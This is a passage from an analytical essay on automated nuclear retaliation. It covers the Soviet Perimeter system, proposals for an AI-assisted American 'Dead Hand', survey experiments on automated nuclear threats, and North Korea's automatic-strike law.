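Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, or, in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A leader who sees a possible attack on radar and expects to die in it has only a few minutes to order retaliation. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait, because the Soviet Union would still hit back if the attack was real. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, no explosion would follow and the system would stand down.

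This argument relies on how much easier it is to confirm an explosion on one's own territory than a launch thousands of kilometres away. The model of Barrett and colleagues suggests how much the extra minutes could help. Its most likely value leaves Russian leaders no time to resolve a false alarm about a nearby submarine. If they could wait 15 minutes instead, and alarms took 3.5 minutes to resolve on average, only about 1.4 percent would remain unresolved. Even the unresolved alarms would do no harm if the leaders kept waiting for an explosion.

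The benefit depends on leaders trusting the system, and the evidence on this is mixed. Surikov said well-informed Soviet leaders doubted their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, and so preferred to strike first if war looked certain. Korobushin, who was responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said the forces' main aim was to launch as soon as they detected an attack. He described a network that could carry an order from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds. This testimony also casts some doubt on the view that Soviet commanders in 1983 would have waited for explosions before launching.

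The Soviet Union therefore kept its ability to launch quickly and added Perimeter as insurance. Neither Yarynich nor Zheleznyakov gave Thompson an example of a leader who waited because Perimeter existed, though they may be right about what the designers intended.

### A false signal in the bunker

The officers in the bunker would decide whether to launch. David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, said in an interview published by Daily Kos (2009) that three or four duty officers would work through a checklist. They would confirm that the system was on, that they had lost contact with the leadership and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that any soldier would launch at that point, since soldiers learn to follow checklists. Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

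Barrett, who led the work on the false-alarm model, wrote a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on how Perimeter could go wrong. In the scenario in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a dispute over missile defence, oil and gas turns into a standoff between Russia and several NATO countries. Russian leaders raise their nuclear alert level and secretly activate Perimeter. Heavy traffic and apparent cyberattacks begin to disrupt the bunker's communications.

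Two days later, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Washington and, two minutes later, another near Moscow. The Moscow explosion trips the sensors and cuts off ordinary radio and television and the bunker's links to headquarters, but some of the bunker's links to the missiles survive. The official in charge has felt the blast and sees that every condition for a launch has been met, but does not know about the explosion near Washington, which would suggest that the United States was not the attacker. The official has an hour to decide whether to fire at the United States.

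In this scenario, every part of Perimeter works as designed and a human still makes the decision. The safeguard fails because that person has almost no information beyond the signals Perimeter was built to collect. The safeguard is bypassed by accident, or by deception if the attackers wanted Russia to blame the United States.

Perimeter's two main conditions, an explosion and a loss of contact, are not independent checks, because one bomb near Moscow could satisfy both, whoever set it off. Barrett also mentions that an attack by a third country, such as China, could destroy communications and cause explosions at almost the same time. The American rule that both satellites and radar must detect an attack is more robust, because a fault in one type of sensor does not normally cause a false detection by the other.

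Meteorites are a less serious worry. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight asteroids a year explode with the force of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they fall at random, one would explode within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once every 2,000 years. Perimeter would be on only if this happened during a crisis. Using Barrett and colleagues' assumption that crises take up 0.1% to 0.2% of the time, the chance of this is less than one in a million a year, and Perimeter would also have to lose contact with headquarters. The risk is higher if Russia leaves the system on in calm periods, or if a common cause produces both the signs of an explosion and the loss of contact.

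Barrett does not conclude that Russia should scrap Perimeter. A reliable version could be safer than launching on warning, because leaders would feel less pressure to use their missiles before losing them. But it would have to resist tampering and distinguish an American attack from a terrorist bomb. Seismic and radiation sensors can help detect a nuclear explosion, but they cannot easily identify who was responsible.

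Perimeter's secrecy also limited its value, because a system of guaranteed retaliation cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter. The Soviet Union's chief arms negotiator had not heard of it either. Thompson attributes the secrecy partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. Perimeter could still reassure the few Soviet leaders who knew about it, but it gave American planners no additional reason to avoid a strike on Moscow.

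### The case for an American Dead Hand

The United States built some of the same components, including command rockets and sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. Thompson writes that it never combined them into a system like Perimeter because it feared accidents. Instead, from 1961 to 1990 it kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, with a crew that could order a launch if the ground centres were destroyed, and it told the Soviet Union about this. Blair regarded this kind of delegated authority as the American version of the doomsday machine, though it relied more on people and less on machinery than Perimeter did.

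In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that this was no longer enough because the time between detection and impact was shrinking. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, but missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin cited an estimate of six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, and warned that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system with little or no warning. A president might then be unable to assess the attack, choose a response and send the order in time.

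Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could station weapons close to its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin see serious drawbacks in each. Their fourth option is an AI-based system that would detect an attack, select a response the president had approved beforehand and direct the forces to carry it out.

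*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) developed the idea further. Soon after taking office, the president would study a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the choice that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch itself. The president could also use the system to coerce an adversary during a crisis, by switching it to automatic and telling them so.

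Lowther and McGiffin say that this would not give AI the authority to decide, because the president would have chosen the responses. But the president would have done so for imagined attacks, perhaps years earlier, and in automatic mode nobody would have to judge whether the actual warning was true. At most, a human would be on the loop, and only if someone had time to switch the system off.

Despite its name, the proposal also differs from Perimeter in what triggers it. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, whereas the American system in automatic mode could launch on warning, after sensors had detected incoming weapons but before any had exploded. The argument that Perimeter lets leaders wait out a false alarm therefore does not apply to the American system, which would act during the minutes in which officers discovered the errors of 1979 and 1980.

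To guard against false alarms, they propose having several algorithms of different designs assess the same data, with a human stepping in if the results differ. This would work well against unrelated errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three algorithms misclassifies one harmless event in a hundred as an attack. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong once in a million events. But if false data that could mislead all three arrived once in 10,000 events, they would all be wrong about a hundred times as often. The test scenario of November 1979 was false data of this kind. Algorithms reading only the warning display might all have classified the attack as real, though ones with direct access to the sensors might have detected that the sensor data didn't match the display, as officers did.

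### Replies to the proposal

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argues that the new weapons have not changed much. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary long-range missile, so it gives leaders more warning, though its target is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports but not the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could hit Washington with little warning, but that was also true during the Cold War.

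O'Brien also points out that some American missile submarines are always at sea, so a surprise attack cannot destroy the ability to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a submarine needs an order and a strike on the leadership might leave nobody to send one. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts, backup communications, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft and letters of last resort like those on British submarines. These measures address the loss of the leadership without requiring a machine to interpret a warning.

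The remaining objection is that the system could make mistakes. An adversary has every reason to feed false data to American sensors before a war and to attack the sensors once it starts. Lowther and McGiffin had cited computers' mastery of the board game Go, but O'Brien notes that a Go player can always see where the pieces are. People also struggle with missing and misleading information, so this does not prove that they would always do better than a computer. They can, however, hold back when something seems wrong, as Petrov did. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile launched because of a coding error, and O'Brien adds that a computer cannot be held accountable. He would use AI to help sort intelligence but not to make the decision.

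AI has improved greatly since 2019, which weakens arguments based on its limits at the time. Shared false data is still a problem, because even a perfect analyst can reach the wrong conclusion if every available source is corrupt.

### Where the human decision goes

Each of these ways of surviving a decapitation strike takes the human decision away from an informed leader at the time of the attack. Under predelegation a general decides, and under Perimeter officers in a bunker do. A letter of last resort leaves the decision with a prime minister who may be dead and a captain who has lost contact. In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, the president still decides, but does so before the crisis.

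Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect states to accept riskier automation the more they fear losing their ability to retaliate. The Soviet case fits, since the generals who feared an American first strike also commissioned designs for automatic retaliation. Fear led them to loosen human control, but if Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich are right, they refused to put the automatic designs into service, even in the 1980s.

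One option Barrett thinks the United States should consider, without recommending it outright, is to stop developing electromagnetic-pulse weapons that could seem aimed at Russian command links. Officers in the Perimeter bunker who knew about such weapons would be more likely to mistake an ordinary communications fault for the start of an American nuclear attack. The United States could also make Russia less likely to switch Perimeter on by not appearing to prepare a disabling first strike.

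## An experiment on threats backed by automatic launch

Lowther and McGiffin proposed automatic launch mainly to deter an attack on the United States. But a state could also use it to get away with an attack of its own, by seizing a neighbour's territory and announcing that a computer would fire nuclear weapons if anyone came to help. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments on how British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) would respond to such a threat. Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to the MPs. In two of the three experiments, it also made people less willing to intervene.

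### Making a suicidal threat believable

A threat works only if its target thinks the other side might carry it out. If both states have a second-strike capability, a state that uses a nuclear weapon risks being destroyed in retaliation, so a threat to use one over a small piece of territory looks like a bluff. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) treats this as a general problem with threats that would harm the threatener if carried out. One of its four remedies is for the threatener to commit himself irrevocably to carrying out the threat.

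Scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats can overcome this problem. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its arsenal would make India accept their presence, but India fought back.

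In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) makes the classic argument that such threats can work. He pictures two adversaries roped together near the edge of a chasm. If one says he will jump unless the other gives in, the other has little reason to believe him. But the brink is a curved slope that gets steeper further down, and neither climber can tell exactly how great the risk of slipping is. The first climber does not have to convince the other that he is willing to die, because by stepping onto the slope he creates a real danger that he will fall despite his best efforts and drag the other with him.

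Schelling calls this tactic brinkmanship, and the threat behind it a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener says only that a war may start, whether or not anyone wants it. A small risk is easier to threaten than a certain disaster, but it accumulates. At 1 percent a week, a rate Schelling uses as an example, the chance of war is about 10 percent after ten weeks and 41 percent after a year. Either side can end the risk by giving in, so each has a reason to hold out a little longer in the hope that the other will give in first.

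Schelling's ideal device for this purpose is a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, at odds the Russians know, and if the wrong number comes up, the box sets off total war. Its owner has to show the Russians that the box will keep running until they comply and that nobody can stop it. In a footnote, Schelling adds that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because the enemy then has less reason to prolong the danger by testing the owner's nerve.

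Unlike the box, an automatic launch system is meant to fire if, and only if, the other side crosses a stated line. Schwartz and Horowitz compare it to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The system still involves chance, because its sensors could wrongly report that the other side has crossed the line.

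States have other ways to make a nuclear threat more believable, such as giving launch authority to junior officers, keeping missiles on high alert or making threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. In all of these cases, a person must still decide to launch and might back out. A computer would launch even if this meant national suicide, unless someone had programmed it not to.

### The Estonian scenario

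Participants in the experiments read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025. All participants first read a version with an ambiguous threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia but did not mention nuclear weapons.

They then read a version with an explicit threat. Putin said that Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. The threat came in two forms, and in the human-controlled form Putin would make the final decision. In the automated form, a computer would make the final decision, and Putin also announced that artificial intelligence systems would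 launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed in both forms that Putin had given the order, and in the automated form they also confirmed that the system was on.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on three groups, having registered their hypotheses in advance:

- In September 2023 they recruited 800 members of the public, matched to the census on sex, age and ethnicity. About half read each form of the explicit threat, assigned at random.
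- In February 2024 they repeated the experiment on about 1,060 people, without the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. This left open the possibility that somebody could override the automated system, which would put a human on the loop.
- In October 2024 they surveyed 117 MPs with the 2024 wording. Because the sample was so small, every MP read both forms of the explicit threat, in random order.

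Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which measured how believable the threat was. They said how strongly they supported or opposed British participation in a NATO operation that crossed the line, which measured whether the threat worked. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

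### What changed people's minds

In the 2023 sample, 35 percent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat that named nuclear weapons. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they made people see it as more dangerous and raised support for a significant increase in defence spending.

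The MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use also rose, but by less, from about 34 percent after the ambiguous threat to 39 percent after either explicit one. Comparisons between the ambiguous and explicit threats are less reliable than those between the two explicit forms, because the ambiguous threat always came first. Some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell that the second threat was meant to be more alarming.

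The effects of automation were less consistent. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| Outcome | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher (p < 0.001) | Significantly higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower (p < 0.05) | Lower, but not significant | 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) |
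| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO holds back | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if automation had no effect. A value below 0.001 implies that the 95 percent confidence interval around the 12.3 points is no wider than about 5 to 20 points. Part of the effect on willingness to intervene in 2023 was an increase in strong opposition. Of those who read the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the human-controlled one. Even so, more than four in ten people in each group supported crossing it.

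Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to create further disadvantages for Russia by making people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. In the 2023 sample, it had no significant effect on any of these. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already made people so wary of Russia that automation could add little. They did not ask the MPs these questions.

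Part of automation's effect on the public may come from the wording rather than the loss of human control. The automated version included an extra public announcement by Putin and confirmation from the intelligence agencies, either of which could make a threat sound more serious even with a person still in charge. An experiment in which Putin announced just as emphatically that he would keep the decision for himself would help separate the effect of the wording from that of automation.

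### Backing down without believing the threat more

The MPs' answers are puzzling because they thought a nuclear attack about equally likely under either explicit threat, yet fewer of them would cross the line if the threat was automated. Their answers were precise enough to show a 3.6-point difference between the ambiguous and human-controlled threats, so they would probably have shown a 12-point effect of automation if there had been one.

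Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. In that case, automation could help a coercer even if the threatened politicians do not think an attack is any more likely.

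The result could also be due to chance. A drop of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is a net change of ten or eleven people, and if the test was an ordinary two-sided one, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 17 points. The researchers also compared the two threats on three outcomes. If automation affected none of them and the three tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would still be about 14 percent. In the larger public sample of 2024, where respondents read the same wording, automation had no significant effect on willingness to intervene.

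There is a further reason to doubt that people were weighing the risks in a simple way. Let p be the chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line and q the chance of a mistaken launch if it does not. Let L be the loss from a nuclear attack and G the gain from defending Estonia. Crossing the line adds p − q to the risk, so a government comparing expected costs and benefits should back down if

(p − q) × L > G.

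Automation raises p, but it may also raise q, and backing down offers no protection against a mistaken launch. In the 2023 public sample, p rose by about 12 points and q by about 13, so the gap between them hardly changed. For the MPs, the gap was about 12 points under human control and 11 under automation. On these averages, automation gave neither group an extra reason to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident could itself push the target to back down. That would make sense if Russia switched the system off once NATO gave in, because a quick retreat would then shorten the period of danger. Schelling's black box does stop when the enemy complies. But Russia might leave the system on to protect the territory it had taken, and NATO would then have given up Estonia and would still face the risk of a mistaken launch.

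The setting also limits how far the results apply to real crises. Britain is a nuclear power with a treaty obligation to defend Estonia, which should make its people harder to intimidate than those of many other countries. But Russia has already built a partly automated system, Perimeter, so a Russian threat of this kind may sound more plausible than one from another state. Few of the MPs would take part in a real decision, and all of them answered without intelligence briefings, contact with allies or any danger to themselves. Their views still matter, because a prime minister who expects Parliament and the public to oppose intervention has less freedom to order it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it.

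### Showing that nobody can stop it

Respondents did not have to judge whether Russia had really handed the decision to a computer, because that was part of the scenario. A real government would have to find out for itself, and Russia would have a strong reason to exaggerate the computer's role.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a coercer could test the system in view of the other side, announce it publicly so that retreat would be embarrassing, or describe it in private messages to the target government. A test could show that a computer can launch a missile, but not that the leader had left the computer in charge afterwards or had no secret way to stop it. Most leaders would want a way to stop it, because otherwise a sensor fault could start a war that destroyed their own country.

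Horowitz and colleagues observe that the effects of software are difficult to demonstrate before a crisis, which makes it harder for a state to prove that it has automated its launch. A state that cannot prove this is like a driver who has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. It has given up control without frightening its opponent, which is worse than either keeping control or visibly giving it up.

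Letting foreign experts inspect the code would be more convincing, but it would teach them how to disable or deceive the system, and the coercer could change the code after they left. Spies might provide better evidence because the coercer would not have chosen what they saw, though it could feed false information to spies it knew about.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated threat can have an effect even if the target only thinks the system might be real, and that a coercer might even prefer to be vague about it. But doubt should weaken the effect. If the effect were proportional to people's confidence that the system was real, someone who thought there was a one-in-four chance of that would raise their estimate of the likelihood of a nuclear attack by only about 3 points, instead of 12.3. The experiments do not show how people would respond to such doubts, because everyone received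 the same confirmation.

The features that would make the threat convincing would also make the system dangerous. In the scenario, Russia's computers launch a nuclear weapon if they detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft, a much lower threshold than the nuclear explosions that Perimeter reportedly requires. NATO aircraft could be in the air near Estonia for many reasons, and the system would have to tell an attack from a patrol while both sides were jamming each other's sensors. An officer who could cancel the launch might catch a mistake, as officers did in 1979 and 1980. But if NATO knew about that officer, it would have less reason to believe the threat.

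### Removing the human to gain an advantage

The earlier cases suggest that states loosen human control mainly when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. Easing that fear would not remove the motive for automating launch in these experiments. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) contrast Perimeter, which they regard as fundamentally defensive, with a system meant to stop others from reversing a conquest. A state with a perfectly secure arsenal might still want the second kind, because its threats are hard to believe when its enemy can retaliate.

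Other states might have similar reasons. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a risk-tolerant state facing a stronger conventional army could threaten automatic escalation to limit how far that army would go. They also suggest that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people had to run them. A foreign rival could do little to dissuade such a government from removing human judgement, because its concern would be its own officers.

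The experiments give only weak evidence that a leader would gain much from automating the launch decision. Among the MPs, an explicit threat under human control raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale compared with the ambiguous threat, and the automated threat raised it by 0.56. A leader could therefore get about 70 percent of the benefit while keeping the power to back down. Leaders also tend to guard their control over nuclear weapons, and one who automated the decision would be trusting his survival to a warning system. The experiments measured how the targets of a threat would react and didn't test whether any leader would choose to make it.

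A threat backed by automatic launch works only if the other side learns of it in time and can still back down. If NATO aircraft were already attacking Russian forces in Estonia, switching on the system would amount to ordering a nuclear launch, and Putin would again be making a threat that was suicidal to carry out. NATO could therefore make automation less useful by committing itself early, for example by stationing aircraft in Estonia with standing orders to respond to an invasion. But if Russia expected this, it would have a reason to activate its system before invading. If both sides committed themselves before either knew what the other had done, neither could stop the war.

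## North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

Since 2022, North Korean law has contained a threat similar to the fictional automated one in those experiments. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons and provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The threat seems meant mainly to protect Kim, whom South Korea and the United States have made plans to target, whereas the fictional one protected a conquest. Outsiders do not know whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch the strike, or whether it would happen at all.

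### The text of the law

North Korea's parliament adopted the law on 8 September 2022 to replace one from 2013. Article 3, on command, has three clauses, which the South Korean defence analyst Lee Sangkyu describes in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*. The first gives Kim "monolithic command". The second sets up a state nuclear command organisation to help him make and carry out decisions. The third covers an attack on this command system.

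Under the law's third clause, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command and control system. Smith (2022), in *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, quotes this wording from the English text issued by KCNA, the state news agency. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", according to Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Its targets would include the enemy's command centre and the place the attack came from.

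The trigger is broad. The clause does not mention Kim's death. It also requires neither a nuclear explosion nor a loss of contact with the leadership, the two conditions that Perimeter reportedly waits for. A conventional missile that hit a communications bunker could satisfy the clause while Kim was alive and able to give orders. The clause also leaves open who would judge that the system was in danger. The word "immediately" matters as much as "automatically", because it appears to rule out any delay to check what has happened.

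The law also lists five conditions for using nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, one is an actual or imminent attack on the leadership or the nuclear command body. Davenport doubts that the law would stop Kim from changing policy, since the parliament that passed it is largely symbolic. The law is therefore better evidence of what Kim wants his enemies to believe than of what his officers would do.

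### What the 2026 constitution adds

North Korea's parliament amended the constitution in March 2026. South Korea's government released a copy in May, and North Korea posted the official text in November. Reddy (2026) writes in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* that the official text confirmed the changes already reported.

The old constitution put Kim in command of all the armed forces but did not single out the nuclear ones. The new Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the state office Kim holds, according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). In that translation, he "may also delegate" the power to use nuclear weapons to the command organisation that the 2022 law set up. The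 institute's commentary says that he "should" delegate, but 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) agrees with the translation that delegation is optional.

In May several news outlets reported a much stronger claim, that the constitution now required a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy killed Kim. This goes beyond both legal texts. *North Korea Adopts Law Mandating Automatic Nuclear Strike* (UNITED24 Media) and *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) both credited the story to the British newspaper The Telegraph.

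| | 2022 law, Article 3 | 2026 constitution, Article 89 | Press reports, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An attack that endangers the nuclear command system | None stated | The killing of Kim |
| Consequence | An automatic and immediate nuclear strike | None stated, though Kim may delegate authority at any time | The military must launch a nuclear strike |

The words "automatically and immediately" come from the 2022 law, although the reports quoted them as if they were new. Bulin distinguishes the law from the constitution in the body of *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, but the headline conflates them.

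Analysts disagree about how much Article 89 changed. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation in connection with nuclear command. According to 38 North, it very probably just publicises wartime plans that have existed for years. Both could be right if North Korea had planned for delegation long before mentioning it.

Article 89 would not by itself solve the problem of a surprise attack, because Kim has to delegate his authority while he is alive and in contact with the recipients. If he waited for a crisis and a missile killed him or cut him off first, nobody else would have the right to launch. He could avoid this by signing an instruction in advance, as Eisenhower did, but Article 89 does not show whether he has.

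### A machine, a standing order or a bluff

Lee Sangkyu reads "automatically" almost literally. In APLN's commentary, he argues that seeing delegation in the law reads too much into it. He says North Korea will probably try to build something like Perimeter in the long term, though this depends on the country's technology. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, told Smith in 2022 that such a system seemed unlikely for the time being.

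North Korea's weak early-warning network would not rule out a machine like Perimeter, which does not have to detect missiles in flight. A machine that met the wording of the law would be harder to build, because it would have to recognise when the command system was merely in danger and distinguish an attack from a power cut or a broken cable.

Panda expected North Korea to rely on people instead. For example, a senior party official could confirm that Kim had died in a conflict, and this would authorise the release of nuclear weapons. The strike would be automatic in that nobody would have to decide again whether to retaliate, but a person would still have to decide that the conditions had been met.

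In North Korea's nuclear exercises, people handle the orders. North Korea Leadership Watch's *KJU Attends and Guides Tactical Nuclear Weapons Counterattack Simulation* reproduces the state media report of a drill in March 2023. On the first day, units repeatedly practised issuing and receiving a nuclear attack order in various simulated emergencies. On the second, they checked the procedures for authenticating the final order and the system for approving a launch. They then fired a missile with a mock warhead, which flew 800 kilometres and exploded 800 metres above the sea.

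In April 2024 North Korea tested what it called its "nuclear trigger". NK News describes the drill as a test of whether Kim could keep control of weapons spread across the country, although the name suggests a device that fires by itself. The drill began with a nuclear crisis alert, after which the units activated the command system and simulated a nuclear launch, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[News Terms] North Korea Threatening the South with a 'Nuclear Trigger'*.

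Both drills make a human chain of command more plausible than a fully automatic system. However, Kim was present at both, and the accounts describe forces carrying out an order from above. The third clause concerns what happens when no order comes, and the accounts do not describe what a unit would do then. State media also had a strong incentive to make the system look fast and reliable.

Another possibility is that the clause describes a system North Korea never set up, whereas the Soviet Union built Perimeter but kept it secret. Panda thought the clause's basic purpose was to tell the United States and South Korea that killing North Korea's leaders would not prevent nuclear retaliation. Kim could send that message without giving anyone else the power to launch.

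Even if the threat of automatic retaliation is a bluff, it could deter an attacker who cannot rule out that it is real. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives an estimate of 60 to 100 North Korean nuclear weapons. Suppose an attack killed Kim and destroyed 90 percent of them, leaving six to ten. If only Kim could authorise their launch, none would be fired. If there were a one-in-four chance that someone else could, and that person would launch them all, the attacker would face an average of 1.5 to 2.5 nuclear launches.

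A standing order seems the most likely of the three readings. It requires little technology, and it fits both the reported drills and the reference to a plan decided in advance. But the evidence is limited, and the same evidence would exist if Kim had written the clause purely for show.

### Why Kim's control makes him a target

Centralised control makes a decapitation strike more tempting, and South Korea has built part of its defence around the option of such a strike. Its Kill Chain plan calls for pre-emptive strikes on North Korean missiles, and possibly on senior leaders, if an attack looks imminent. A companion plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, also targets the leadership. American and South Korean forces have practised such strikes together. According to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, cited by Smith, the Trump administration privately updated its own decapitation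 plans in 2017. Kim named Kill Chain in his speech on the 2022 law.

Events in 2026 gave Kim Jong Un more reason to worry. On 3 January, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 28 February, an Israeli strike, part of a joint campaign with the United States, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Bulin links the constitutional change to both events, while Andrei Lankov, a Korea specialist cited by UNITED24 Media, links it to Iran.

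The automatic clause was already more than three years old when Khamenei was killed in Tehran, so his death cannot explain it. The killing may have persuaded Kim to advertise an existing plan more prominently, which would fit the timing, since the parliament met about three weeks later. 38 North thinks the published constitution combines amendments from several sessions since 2021, which makes it hard to date the idea behind Article 89.

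The attack on Iran also exposed a weakness in any plan to delegate launch authority to a committee. By Bulin's account, about forty senior military figures died in the attack. Delegation does little good if the committee's members meet in the same building as the leader, so at least one would have to stay elsewhere, with working communications and whatever codes the weapons require.

The way North Korea deploys its nuclear weapons gives it another reason to delegate launch authority. It has been spreading them across mobile launchers and other platforms so that more would survive an attack. The Institute for the Study of War points out that units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with central command and be unable to join in retaliation. It considers the option to delegate probably necessary but not sufficient to solve this. Kim might have to pass authority further down, to the units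 themselves. In 2022 analysts warned that giving lower commanders this authority in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely, as reported in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*.

### Whether Kim would share the power to launch

A subordinate who can launch nuclear weapons without Kim depends on him less. The National Defense University's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes the resulting dilemma for Kim, who wants the greatest possible deterrent and military value from his arsenal but also wants to preserve his absolute political authority. The Institute for the Study of War says it is unclear whether he would be willing to delegate launch authority in practice.

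The rest of the new constitution gives further grounds for doubt. According to *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (Oh, 2026), the parliament can no longer recall Kim, who can now veto its laws and has an explicit power to dismiss the premier. South Korea's intelligence service said the changes strengthened "one-man rule", according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIS*. Kim has just removed the last formal checks on his power, so he seems unlikely to give a general the means to start a nuclear war.

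Kim could limit the danger by making the authority to launch take effect only on his death. Whoever confirmed his death would then in effect control the weapons. That official could easily be mistaken during a war, with the capital under attack and the telephones out, or could lie during a coup. Using a machine instead would remove the risk of a disloyal official, but Kim would have to trust that it would not start a war while he was alive.

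Either arrangement could lead to a bypass. Suppose that in a limited conflict South Korea bombs a communications centre to disrupt conventional forces, but the centre also carries nuclear orders. A missile commander loses contact with Pyongyang, concludes that the command system is under attack and follows the plan. A person has authorised the launch, as the safeguard requires, but Kim may be in a bunker with no intention of using nuclear weapons.

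### What South Korean and American restraint could change

South Korea and the United States could make that accident less likely by avoiding nuclear command links and leadership sites in a limited conflict, and by no longer rehearsing attacks on them. This would also weaken Kim's reasons to delegate. But South Korea threatens the leadership partly to deter a North Korean nuclear attack, so it would be giving up a threat it values.

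South Korea's Kill Chain plan calls for a strike when a North Korean attack looks imminent, and North Korea's law allows nuclear use when an attack on important targets is "judged to be on the horizon". Each side could mistake the other's precautions for the preparations it plans to pre-empt. This is what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it is written into both sides' official policies. If South Korea dropped its plans for pre-emptive strikes on North Korean leaders but kept the threat to retaliate, Kim would have one less reason to fire first.

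Kim might not believe it, though. Both allies already said in 2022 that they did not seek to change North Korea's government by force, and he adopted the law anyway. South Korea would still have stealth fighters and submarine-launched missiles that could reach Pyongyang, and a later president could revive the plan.

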